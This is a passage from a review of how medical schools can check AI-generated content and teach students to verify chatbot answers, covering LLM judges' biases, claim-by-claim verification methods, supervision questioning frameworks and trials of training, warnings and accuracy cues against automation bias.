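Students averaged 77% on GPT-4o's questions and 48% on the teacher's, but both sets separated strong from weak students about equally well. Both averages fall within the 40% to 80% range that Laupichler and colleagues consider normal. However, if the real exam resembles the teacher's questions, a student who practises only with GPT-4o's may expect a much higher mark than they get. The study involved a single teacher, who may write unusually hard questions, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. To account for the gap, a school can try AI-written questions on a few students first or mix them with old exam questions of known difficulty.

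These statistics can also expose a wrong answer key after the test. If the key is wrong and the best students know the right answer, they lose the mark while weaker students sometimes gain it, and discrimination turns negative. This might not work for the femoral vein question, because most strong students may share the misconception.

Students' opinions are a less useful check. Laupichler and colleagues labelled half of the questions as the teacher's and half as ChatGPT's, but half of the labels in each group were false. Students rated the wording lower when a question was labelled as ChatGPT's, whoever had written it. When grouped by their real author, the questions received about equal ratings for wording.

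### Self-checking and repeated answers

Expert time is expensive, so developers have looked for ways to automate some of the checking. In the simplest method, the model drafts an answer, is told to look for errors in it, and then revises it. A stricter method, chain-of-verification, has the model check each statement in the draft against the available evidence. Basu and Huynh report improvements of 20–35% from methods of this kind. They can work because judging a single statement is often easier than writing a whole answer. But if the model learned something false in training, it may rely on the same error when it checks its draft.

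Another method looks at whether the model gives the same answer each time. Semantic entropy measures this. A program asks the question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose a student asks for a drug's half-life and the program collects ten answers. If all ten agree, H is 0. If four give one figure, three another and three a third, H is about 1.57, which suggests that the model is guessing. Basu and Huynh cite work by Penny-Dimri and colleagues in women's health, where the measure identified likely hallucinations.

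Semantic entropy should work best for rare facts, where a model's guesses change from one attempt to the next. It is much less likely to catch a widespread misconception. For example, a model trained on many texts that claim the brain has ten glial cells for every neuron may repeat this in every answer, which would give an entropy of 0.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can compare a tool's answers with reference answers much faster than a person can. According to *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, experts would have to read about 1,600 to 2,000 pages to evaluate four models on 40 patient cases. In the same paper, however, the scores depended on which model did the grading.

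LLM judges have several known biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists research showing that they can favour an answer because of its position, length or emotional tone, or because they wrote it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found that a longer version of the same answer swayed them more than a change of order. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores also shifted with the wording of the marking scheme, the labels for the scores and the choice of reference answer.

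LLM judges do not all have the same biases. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* found almost no link between an answer's length and its score, and only modest inflation when a judge graded models from its own family. A more serious problem for teaching was that the judge sometimes gave high marks for accuracy to well-organised answers with important errors, for example about how a disease is inherited. Students are likely to miss these errors too. The judge also marked down cautious phrasing more than clinicians did. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution*.

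Human graders have biases too. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* measured how strongly graders favoured answers from their own kind, meaning other humans for people and the same model family for LLMs. The odds of giving these answers a higher rating were 2.65 times as great for humans, 1.66 for Gemini and 1.23 for GPT-5, while MedGemma slightly favoured answers from other sources. GPT-5 graded answers more harshly in Kinyarwanda than in English, and MedGemma graded them more leniently, so a school that teaches in another language can't rely on results from English.

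Better instructions can make an LLM judge more accurate. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a GPT-4o judge whose average error on a scale from 0 to 3 fell from 1.20 to 0.94 when its prompt included examples marked by experts, and to 0.62 with scoring guidelines. The judge also flagged some errors that human reviewers had missed, such as drugs that don't treat asthma in an answer about asthma. But an average error of 0.62 is still about a fifth of the scale. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, GPT-4o's ratings differed significantly from those of medical professionals even though it was instructed to judge as a practising physician would.

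*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports moderate to strong overall agreement between LLM judges and experts. However, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* warns that agreement may change with the task, model, prompt or criteria. A school should therefore compare the judge with its own experts on its own questions. It can also hide the models' names from the judge, use a judge from a different model family and repeat any comparison of two answers in the opposite order.

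Even then, using a judge to decide what experts read first is safer than using it to replace them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 questions are wrong, and that a judge flags 40 of those and 95 of the good ones. Experts then have 135 questions to read instead of 1,000, but ten wrong questions remain among the 865 that passed. If the experts also read 100 of those at random, they have about a 70% chance of finding at least one error and learning that the judge is missing some.

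### How well the research supports these methods

Basu and Huynh found 44 relevant publications from January 2019 to April 2025, including five on medical education. They rated 11 as high quality, 26 as moderate and seven as low. The studies measured such different things that Basu and Huynh did not pool the results, so the ranges they give for each method are not estimates of what a school could expect.

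Some of the ranges are also hard to interpret. For systems in which experts review the output, the paper's table gives 85–95% as the reduction in hallucinations, but its text gives the same range as accuracy. If a tool is wrong 20% of the time, a 90% reduction leaves it wrong 2% of the time, while 90% accuracy leaves it wrong 10% of the time. The table also lists a 20–40% reduction in hallucinations from red teaming, but the abstract describes this as an improvement in detecting them, which doesn't reduce them until someone fixes the tool.

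Basu and Huynh report that retrieval reduces hallucinations by 30–50%, whereas ordinary retrieval made answers slightly worse in the Yale-led evaluation. Basu and Huynh's search ended before that evaluation appeared, and they acknowledge that studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

Zhao, Miao and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2026 and reviewed 157 studies of medical retrieval systems. Their results show how often researchers report the checks that a school would need.

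| Check | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Grading by people | 94 of 157 |
| Agreement between the graders | 26 of those 94 |
| Grading by an LLM judge | 41 of 157 |
| Any control for the judge's biases | 15 of those 41 |
| A separate test of the search | 47 of 157 |
| Checking individual claims against the evidence | 17 of 157 |
| Handling of conflicting sources | 9 of 157 |
| Use or monitoring in real practice | 3 of 157 |

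Some teams may have done more than they reported, but a teacher who reads that experts found a tool accurate usually cannot tell whether those experts agreed with one another. Retesting has the weakest support. Only three studies examined tools in real use, so there is little evidence on how quickly a tool's accuracy changes after release, or how often a school should check it when nothing has visibly changed.

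## Teaching students to check AI answers

A validation protocol lets some errors through, and students also use chatbots that their school never tested. Students are usually told to double-check the output, but a student reading a twelve-sentence answer about heart failure may not know which sentences to check, what to check them against, how much evidence is enough, or when to stop and ask a teacher.

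Students can truthfully report that they double-checked an AI answer even if they verified little of it. Some would only reread the answer to see whether it seems right, but Waldock's students and Zhou's trainees did little better than chance at this. Others would look up one fact, find it correct and trust the rest.

### Checking one claim at a time

Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, propose a more exact method, which they published in September 2026. It is a form of claim-level verification, which means splitting an answer into separate statements and checking each against suitable evidence. They chose the single claim as the unit because one paragraph can combine an accurate definition, an outdated recommendation and a real citation that doesn't support its sentence. The method has five steps:

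1. Deconstruct the answer into claims. If half of a sentence could be right while the other half is wrong, it contains two claims. Details such as the dose, the timing and the type of patient stay attached to the claim, because they often determine what evidence it needs.
2. Classify each claim by what would have to be checked.
3. Calibrate, which means deciding how much evidence the claim needs before anyone relies on it.
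4. Evaluate the evidence by opening a suitable source, judging its quality and noting how far it supports the claim.
5. Decide what to do with the claim, and document the decision so that someone else could repeat the check.

For the second step, Colson and Ballard sort claims into four kinds of target. One claim can involve several of them.

| Target | Question to answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
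| Factuality | Is the claim true? | A current textbook, course notes or drug reference |
| Source support | Does the cited or supplied source say this? | The original passage, not the chatbot's paraphrase |
| Recency and locality | Is it still current, and does it apply here? | The issuing body's latest version, and local policy |
| Patient-specific applicability | Does it suit this patient? | The patient's records, the supervisor and the patient |

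In the third step, a claim needs more evidence if it concerns a particular study or patient rather than an introductory concept, if its subject changes quickly, or if it could cause serious harm. A textbook is enough to confirm that furosemide acts on the kidney. Before relying on the result of a named trial, the student should open the trial report. A dose for a patient with failing kidneys needs an authoritative drug reference and review by a supervisor or other expert.

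The burden does not measure how likely the model is to be wrong. This is a weakness because a student with an hour to spare would do best to check claims where errors are both likely and harmful. Colson and Ballard partly address this by recommending expert review when an introductory explanation covers contested or rarely discussed material. They also recommend it for unfamiliar material, but nearly all material is unfamiliar to a first-year student.

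The fourth step ends in one of six judgements. The evidence may support the claim directly, support it with qualifications, contradict it or not address it. The claim may also go further than the evidence, or the student may be unable to open the source. Two sources that agree may rest on the same study, so counting sources is not enough.

The student then makes one of four decisions:

- Orientation only: the claim can help with low-stakes learning, but needs independent verification before it goes into patient care, graded work, formal records or a publication.
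- Revise: the student corrects or narrows the claim, or credits it to the right source.
- Do not rely: the evidence is missing, contradictory or too weak for the intended use.
- Escalate: the student has gone as far as they can alone and needs a supervisor, pharmacist, librarian or other responsible person to review the claim.

None of the four decisions means "accept", so a claim that the current guideline fully supports has no obvious label. Colson and Ballard describe such claims as "verified" in their sample record, and teachers who use the method may want to add a fifth decision.

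### The Drug X example

Colson and Ballard illustrate the method with an AI-written answer about a fictional drug and disease. The answer states that the 2026 guideline makes Drug X the first choice for every adult with Condition Q. It adds that the drug is safe for people with impaired kidneys and needs no dose change, so this patient should start it today. These two sentences contain five claims.

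| Claim | Main targets | What to check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2026 guideline recommends Drug X | Factuality, recency | Who issued it, its date and its exact recommendation | Revise or do not rely if it is unsupported or out of date |
| It is the first choice for all adults with Condition Q | Source support, factuality | Which patients the recommendation includes and excludes | Narrow it to those patients, or do not rely |
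| It is safe in kidney impairment | Factuality | A drug reference | Revise or do not rely if it is too broad |
| This patient needs no change of dose | Factuality, applicability | The kidney threshold, other drugs and the patient's results | Escalate |
| This patient should start it today | Applicability, locality | Clinical factors, local policy and the patient's wishes | Escalate |

In an invented example, a student carries out these checks and finds that the guideline exists, is current and recommends Drug X as the first choice, so the first claim stands. However, the recommendation covers only adults under 75 without heart failure, so the student narrows the second claim to match.

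The guideline contains nothing about kidneys, so the student opens a drug reference. According to the reference, people with impaired kidneys can take Drug X, but those whose kidney function is below a certain threshold need half the dose. The student adds this condition to the third claim. This patient's latest blood test shows kidney function below the threshold, which contradicts the fourth claim, and the student asks the supervisor about the dose.

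The student needs to discuss the last claim with the supervisor and the patient even if all the other claims are true, because no document can settle it. The patient may take a drug that interacts with Drug X, or may not want another daily tablet.

A student who checked only the first claim would have found a real, current guideline and might then have trusted the answer's dose, which was twice what the patient should take.

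### Limits of the method

Colson and Ballard have not tested whether their method helps students catch more errors. They call for studies that compare it with the ordinary advice to verify AI output.

They also acknowledge practical limits. Checking takes time, subject knowledge, search skills and access to sources, some of which are behind paywalls. The full method may be impractical in urgent care, where it must not delay treatment. Splitting an answer into claims may also overload novices, who are already trying to understand the subject.

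If an answer has 12 claims worth checking and each takes five minutes, the student needs an hour to check them all. Most students would give up long before that, so the method depends on picking the few claims that matter most.

Omissions are a further problem, because none of the four targets covers what an answer leaves out.

Colson and Ballard suggest teaching the method within existing activities, such as journal clubs, where students discuss research papers. In a 60-minute session, students would split up an answer, check the evidence and compare decisions in small groups. Beginners would receive a set of sources so they could practise judging evidence before having to find it. Teachers would give feedback on the written record as well as the conclusion, since a student can reach the right decision by luck.

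### Critiquing a fixed answer

First-year students at the University of Virginia practised checking ChatGPT's answers about genetic diseases they had not yet studied. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine* (Worden, Cruise and colleagues, 2025) describes how a geneticist first collected ChatGPT's answers to ten prompts, each containing a vignette and four clinical questions about the patient.

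The 155 students watched a video on how LLMs work, and each received one prompt with its answer. They had two weeks to write 300–500 words on the answer's accuracy, clarity and completeness, citing four or five sources from the biomedical literature. They then met in groups of nine with a genetic counsellor. The three students in each group who had the same answer compared their critiques and presented the disease as if to the patient's family. The counsellor commented on the presentation's accuracy, and a librarian later gave each student written feedback on the quality of their references.

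Using ten fixed answers let the teachers prepare for the errors students might find. If every student had written a prompt, the teachers would have faced more than 150 different answers.

The students generally found that ChatGPT's answers were useful for a layperson but lacked details a doctor needs for diagnosis and management. They had compared the answers with fuller sources, which is one way to find omissions that checking each claim would miss.

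Worden and colleagues did not measure whether the students became better at spotting errors. They did not give out correct answers either, so a student who wrongly criticised a true statement might not have found out until a later course covered the disease. Comments on the exercise were mostly positive, but some students found the discussion superficial or the essay unnecessary. One objected that ChatGPT was a poor example because it was not trained for medicine. However, Kim, Jeong and colleagues found that the medically trained models they tested hallucinated more than general ones, which weakens this objection.

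In *A Seven‐Step Framework for Structured ChatGPT‐Assisted Pharmacology Learning*, students write the prompts themselves. The teacher tests ChatGPT on the topics beforehand and uses the errors to plan where students should stop and check. Students then verify the output against at least two reliable sources and draw a diagram by hand that links each drug's receptor to its effects. The diagram is useful because a student who has only copied an explanation will probably struggle to draw it.

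### Questioning a trainee about AI use

A supervisor on a ward can check the trainee's reasoning as well as the AI's answer. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, proposes a sequence of questions for doing this, called DEFT-AI. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation for using AI. Two teaching guides explain what the supervisor does at each step: Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for hospital doctors who teach, and *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), a handout from the American allergists' society, AAAAI.

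1. Diagnosis: the supervisor has the trainee reason aloud about the patient, then describe which AI tool they used and what they typed.
2. Evidence: the supervisor asks for findings that support and oppose the diagnosis, and how the trainee verified the AI's output.
3. Feedback: the trainee reflects on where their own reasoning differed from the AI's answer, and which was right.
4. Teaching: the supervisor reinforces both clinical reasoning and AI literacy.
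5. AI recommendation: the supervisor advises the trainee on how to use AI safely in future.

In an invented case, a trainee sees a breathless man with swollen ankles, consults a chatbot and proposes antibiotics for pneumonia. The supervisor asks what the trainee typed and learns that the prompt mentioned the breathlessness and a cough but not the ankles. The trainee then lists the evidence against pneumonia, including a normal temperature, and realises that heart failure fits better. The supervisor reviews the signs of heart failure and recommends writing down a diagnosis before opening the chatbot next time. Checking the chatbot's statements about pneumonia would not have exposed this mistake, because they could all have been true.

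For the teaching step, AAAAI suggests asking the AI to explain its reasoning. The supervisor and trainee can then criticise the explanation, but it is also generated text, not independent evidence. It may mislead the trainee, as the false explanations did in Teng's trial.

DEFT-AI also depends on trainees admitting that they used AI and on supervisors having time to ask. Ochsner reduces DEFT-AI to three questions for ward rounds: what the trainee asked the AI, how they verified the answer, and how it changed their thinking. Supervisors may know less about the tools than their trainees, so *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education*, a notice from Boscardin's university, UCSF, advises them to learn alongside the trainees.

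### A quick checklist for undergraduates

*How to Teach Generative Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Medical Education* (Feigerlova, 2026) offers a shorter procedure for teachers with little time. Students using its VERIFY checklist consider whether the output matches guidelines (validated), contains mistakes (errors) and fits the patient (relevant), what is missing (incomplete), and whether it is biased (fair). They then accept, modify or reject the output (your decision).

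Unlike Colson and Ballard's method, VERIFY covers omissions and lets students accept an answer. It is also quick enough to use on a ward. But asking students whether anything is incorrect amounts to telling them to "double-check the output", and a student who can't see the error will answer no.

Feigerlova recommends teaching error detection first, then bias and uncertainty, and later ethics and accountability. During ward rounds, teachers can also add brief "AI pause points", when everyone stops to question an AI output. In case discussions, students compare their own reasoning with the AI's answer. Practical exams can include AI recommendations, some of them presumably wrong, for students to assess and explain.

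Some of the other advice is less convincing. Feigerlova suggests comparing answers from several AI tools, but models trained on similar texts can share the same misconception. The guide also proposes asking students how confident they feel about evaluating AI. Confidence is a poor measure of skill here, since misleading explanations raised it in Teng's trial. A table in the guide, published in April 2026, lists GPT-4 and Bing as generally having the lowest error rates, which was long out of date by then. Colson and Ballard avoid this problem by setting standards for evidence without naming particular products.

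### What students need to know first

All of these methods work better for a student who knows some medicine. Waldock's students thought, plausibly, that pathology and case-based teaching had helped them judge AI answers. A student who has learned that ACE inhibitors can harm a fetus will question an answer that recommends one in pregnancy, even without a checklist. Colson and Ballard accept that novices may need teachers to show them what needs checking.

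Robert Wachter, a US physician whom Ochsner quotes, similarly says that he knows what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, but that a first- or second-year student is still a novice.

The Virginia exercise shows that sources and time can partly replace this knowledge, since its students criticised answers about diseases they had never studied. But they had two weeks for one answer, whereas a student who reads dozens of answers in a week needs to know enough to choose which ones to look up.

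If students need knowledge to check AI answers, it matters whether studying with AI stops them from acquiring it. Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish three risks: deskilling (losing a skill one already had), never-skilling (failing to develop it), and mis-skilling (learning the AI's errors). *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* warns that verification training itself may leave a trainee "highly proficient at verifying an answer without learning how to generate one". A trainee who has only checked an AI's treatment plans for fractures may be unable to plan treatment when the AI is unavailable or the fracture is unusual.

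The evidence for never-skilling is mostly indirect. Ochsner's slides describe a study of 1,443 colonoscopies at four Polish centres, in which experienced doctors' detection rate without AI fell by a fifth after they had worked with it for three months. This study concerns experts losing an image-reading skill, and a comparison over time can't exclude other causes. The slides also describe a 2018 experiment in which 30 doctors in specialist training followed a computer's wrong readings of heart tracings, the least experienced most often. The experiment is evidence of automation bias, but it doesn't show whether these doctors would fail to learn to read tracings over several years.

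Some evidence also goes against the worry that AI prevents learning. In the pathology trial by Roark and colleagues, students prepared better with a chatbot that made them explain their reasoning. Whether AI prevents learning probably depends on how much of the thinking the student still does.

*Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes that trainees learn to reason independently before using AI, and that schools should perhaps restrict trainees' use of AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. A school could enforce that restriction on a ward, but not at home, where most students already use chatbots. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that even an experienced clinician may know little about a particular presentation, so no single point in training makes someone ready to use AI safely.

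A more practical rule is to think first and consult the AI afterwards. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* proposes a version in which learners write down a leading diagnosis, the alternatives, the mechanism and an initial plan before consulting the AI. They then compare its answer with their own and justify any change. According to the paper, the rule still needs testing. HospiMedica reported greater reliance on explanations seen first, which gives the rule some indirect support.

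Schools can also examine students without AI. *AI In Dental Education* argues that a programme is responsible if it advances students who can perform only with AI. Ochsner's slides suggest replacing one written case report in each block of training with an oral presentation, without notes or AI. This seems worth doing even if the fear of never-skilling is exaggerated, because it would reveal gaps in knowledge whatever their cause.

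### How much of this schools teach

The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* reports that the share of US and Canadian medical schools with AI in the curriculum rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024. These figures don't show how many schools teach students to check AI answers, since a school that only offers a lecture on the ethics of AI could also be counted.

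Figures from students are much lower. In Ochsner's slides, 31.6% of students report any formal AI content in their training. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and use in teaching and training healthcare professionals* surveyed 559 students and staff at one Californian institution in early 2025 and found that 83.2% had used generative AI but only 7.9% had received formal training in it. Some schools have probably added training since, and an elective or a new first-year session would not reach every student.

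Teaching students to verify AI answers seems rarer than teaching about AI in general. Feigerlova reports that schools rarely teach students to check outputs against guidelines or research papers. *Artificial Intelligence Integration in U.S. Healthcare Professional Degree Programs*, a 2026 review, cites an earlier review in which only two of 21 papers on AI curricula described a framework. *AI Integration in Spanish Undergraduate Medical Education* describes the worldwide move from recommendations to courses as uneven and fragmented.

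Professional bodies have begun to set common expectations. In November 2025 the American Medical Association committed to widening access to AI training for students and doctors (Henry, 2025, *Boost health AI training across medical education continuum*). An international committee organised by the AAMC's MedBiquitous programme has released frameworks for AI in medical education.

The AAMC has also developed national AI competencies for students, trainees and practising doctors, with release planned for autumn 2026. It now lists *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* among its publications. Competencies describe what learners should be able to do, but schools still have to design the teaching, find staff who can deliver it and decide how to test it. The AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* reports that Wachter and two other speakers at its annual meeting on November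 7, 2026, were still urging school leaders to quickly change what and how they teach.

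## Trials of training, warnings and accuracy cues

Hardly anyone has tested whether students who learn to check AI answers catch more errors. Researchers have run trials of related remedies, such as general AI training and printed warnings, and have planned a trial of cues that show how much to trust an answer. A remedy works if people reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, but few of these trials measured both.

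### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six vignettes in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. For each vignette, they could consult their usual resources and, if they chose, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o.

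The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unaltered and another 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

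| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the adjusted loss in reasoning score on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The planted errors could not affect the rest, so the loss among those who read the advice was probably larger.

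The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training does not remove the vulnerability. It cannot show whether training reduces it, because everyone was trained. That would take four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or flawed advice. The benefit of training would then be

(untrained, sound − untrained, flawed) − (trained, sound − trained, flawed).

The Pakistani trial measured the loss only in trained physicians, which was 14 points. If untrained physicians would lose 25 points, training prevents a loss of 11. If they would also lose 14, training has no effect. If they would lose only eight, training increases the loss by six points, perhaps because trained physicians feel safer relying on the tool. An earlier Pakistani trial of 60 physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, can't provide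 the missing figure for untrained physicians because everyone in it was trained too.

One strength of planted errors is that the result does not depend on how often GPT-4o was wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but physicians may be just as likely to follow the ones they encounter.

### A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three vignettes and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, which always explained why the diagnosis they had rejected was correct. Students were randomly assigned to see the feedback with or without the notice prominently displayed. They could then change their answer.

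Students switched diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the notice and 15.9% with it (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). The trial found no effect, but it was too imprecise to rule out that the notice cuts the switching rate to roughly 8% or raises it to roughly 32%. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the feedback, compared with 51% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.059).

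Kıyak and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice, a standard measure of how far people move towards an adviser's opinion:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose a student thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has pneumonia. An adviser is certain that it is pneumonia, and the student raises the estimate to 45%. The weight of advice is (45 − 20) / (100 − 20), or about 0.31. A student who ignored the adviser would score 0, and one who adopted the advice completely would score 1.

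The mean in the trial was 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students gave ChatGPT's advice too little weight, and that their trust was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it. The comparison is doubtful because studies of advice usually ask for numerical estimates, which people can move part of the way towards the advice. These students had only two options, so each decision would score 0 or 1 and the mean would be the share of switches. The published figures fit this reading, since the mean is close to the switching rate and the standard deviation of 0.36 is what zeros and ones with that mean would produce.

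The student in the pneumonia example changed their estimate about as much as people in the earlier studies did, but still thinks pneumonia is less likely than not. In a two-option test, that student would keep the original diagnosis and score 0. The students in the trial may therefore have taken the advice more seriously than 0.15 suggests.

There is also no way to tell whether they should have given it more weight, because Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, and neither switching nor staying was a mistake. This is a sensible way to measure how easily advice moves people, but cases with no wrong answer cannot test the more useful questions about warnings. A warning might help a student notice a false statement, prompt them to look up a doubtful one, or make them reject a correct answer.

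Two other features of the trial probably made the notice seem less effective. The students committed to a diagnosis before they read the advice, whereas students in Teng's trial read false explanations first and mostly followed them. ChatGPT also shows its ordinary users much the same notice, so many students in the group without it had presumably read it before.

### When a warning does help

Warnings worked better in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which reports three experiments on a simulated medical task. Participants looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and used the more common colour to decide whether the patient had a fictitious disease. A fictitious AI system labelled each picture. It labelled 50 of the 60 pictures correctly and mislabelled the other ten, which were the only pictures with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

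In the first experiment, 175 university students were told either that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about accuracy. During the second half of the assisted task, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors on the misleading pictures than students told nothing about accuracy. The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either other group.

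Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off to see whether people would keep making its mistake on their own. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ significantly at this stage. In the second, with 198 people, a general warning about errors and bias reduced these repeated mistakes. The third added a group that never had the AI. This group made fewer errors than people who had the AI and a warning, so the warning prevented only part of the harm.

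The students who had no accuracy figure made the best estimate of the AI's error rate, 22% against a true rate of 17%, but still followed its wrong labels most often. Knowing how often an AI is wrong does not help much unless you can tell which of its answers are wrong.

This may explain why a warning worked here and not in the trial by Kıyak and colleagues. Anyone can see which colour is more common in a picture after a warning makes them look again, but a first-year student who looks again at an outdated blood pressure threshold will see nothing wrong with it. The experiments also differ in other ways, such as the number of decisions and the kind of adviser, so this is only a plausible explanation.

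### Accuracy cues

A general warning is the same for every answer, right or wrong, but a cue that changes from one answer to the next could show people which answers to check.

Lahore University of Management Sciences' planned trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, aims to reduce physicians' uncritical acceptance of automated output when they use LLMs such as ChatGPT-5.1. Physicians would get two kinds of cue, one about the model's general accuracy and one specific to each case. The registry record lists the trial as not yet enrolling.

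If the same physicians get both cues, the trial won't show which of them helps. The case-specific cue seems more likely to help, because a general accuracy figure is an average and doesn't identify the cases where a model does badly. For example, the AI in Vicente and Matute's task was right 83% of the time overall but never right about one type of picture.

The obvious worry is a cue that is itself wrong. Suppose that other models give each recommendation a red or green rating and, with invented numbers, that physicians accept 50% of wrong recommendations when they have no rating. With one, they accept only 20% of the wrong recommendations marked red, but 90% of those marked green, because the colour reassures them. If the rating marks a share s of the wrong recommendations red, physicians accept

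0.2s + 0.9(1 − s)

of them overall.

| Wrong recommendations marked red | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|
| 90% | 27% |
| 70% | 41% |
| 57% | 50% |
| 40% | 62% |

On these numbers, a rating that catches fewer than 57% of the errors leaves physicians worse off than no rating. The threshold depends on how much people trust the colours, and it rises as they trust green more.

Other models are a poor check on misconceptions they share, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. They should catch errors such as an invented test result more easily, because several models are unlikely to invent the same one.

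A red mark on a correct recommendation also does harm if it makes someone abandon good advice. An average score combines all these effects. To judge whether a rating is safe, it would help to have four separate results, for right and wrong advice under each colour. The result for wrong advice marked green matters most.

### Courses that tested performance with AI

The largest study of training is Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026), *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners and Internists*, with 326 physicians from 39 countries. The physicians first took a multiple-choice test on diagnosis, treatment and counselling without AI. They then watched a 1.5-hour online course, which included instructions to evaluate AI output and its reasoning instead of accepting it unquestioned, and took a similar test with GPT-4 allowed.

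The mean score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share of physicians who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. General practitioners gained 23.7 points and internists 13.7. The two sets of questions were of similar difficulty, and half the physicians took the sets in the opposite order, so easier questions don't explain the rise.

Access to GPT-4 might explain the entire gain, because the physicians had both the course and the chatbot for the second test and neither for the first, and there was no control group. A physician who skipped the course and copied GPT-4's answers might have improved as much. Qunaibi and colleagues argue that a control group was impractical because the course was what attracted people to the study. They could have let half the physicians use GPT-4 in the second test before taking the course, which would have kept the incentive and isolated the effect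 of training.

The study also did not test resistance to wrong advice. Physicians asked GPT-4 their own questions, and the researchers planted no errors. Some of GPT-4's answers must have been wrong, but none of the planned outcomes separates the questions it answered wrongly from the rest. After the course the physicians had more confidence in AI's accuracy, which may be justified but would be concerning in a study of automation bias. Only about a fifth of the eligible physicians completed everything, and they were probably keener than the others.

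In *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, researchers randomly assigned doctors to five minutes of training in either ChatGPT or literature searching. Only the ChatGPT group then used ChatGPT, so this trial also could not separate the effect of training from that of access.

*Effectiveness and students' perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education* comes closer to addressing verification. In Sri Lanka, 59 final-year medical students spent 90 minutes with a tutor who guided them in interpreting and criticising ChatGPT's output on obstetrics and gynaecology, while 28 others used ChatGPT alone. Rotations and availability determined the groups, so allocation was not random, and the study measured students' knowledge of the subject.

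Many courses measure only how students rate their own skills. In *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*, the self-rated AI literacy of 139 fifth-year students rose from 3.57 to 4.23, a large effect by the usual standards. Students who have just finished a course on AI would probably rate themselves higher whether or not they could spot more errors.

Brief education can also change which questions people intend to ask. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, studied 592 Australian adults without a university education. Those who watched a short animation were less inclined to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions than those who saw images (2.42 against 2.69 on a five-point scale). Asking fewer of these questions can reduce people's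 exposure to dangerous errors, but recognising such errors is a different skill.

### The Charité experiment

An experiment at the Charité medical school in Berlin has the comparison that the Pakistani trial lacks. Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of interacting with a large language model compared with a human coach*, set out a plan to randomly assign 158 fourth-year medical students to one of four groups:

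| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Human coach | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | Group 3 | Group 4 |

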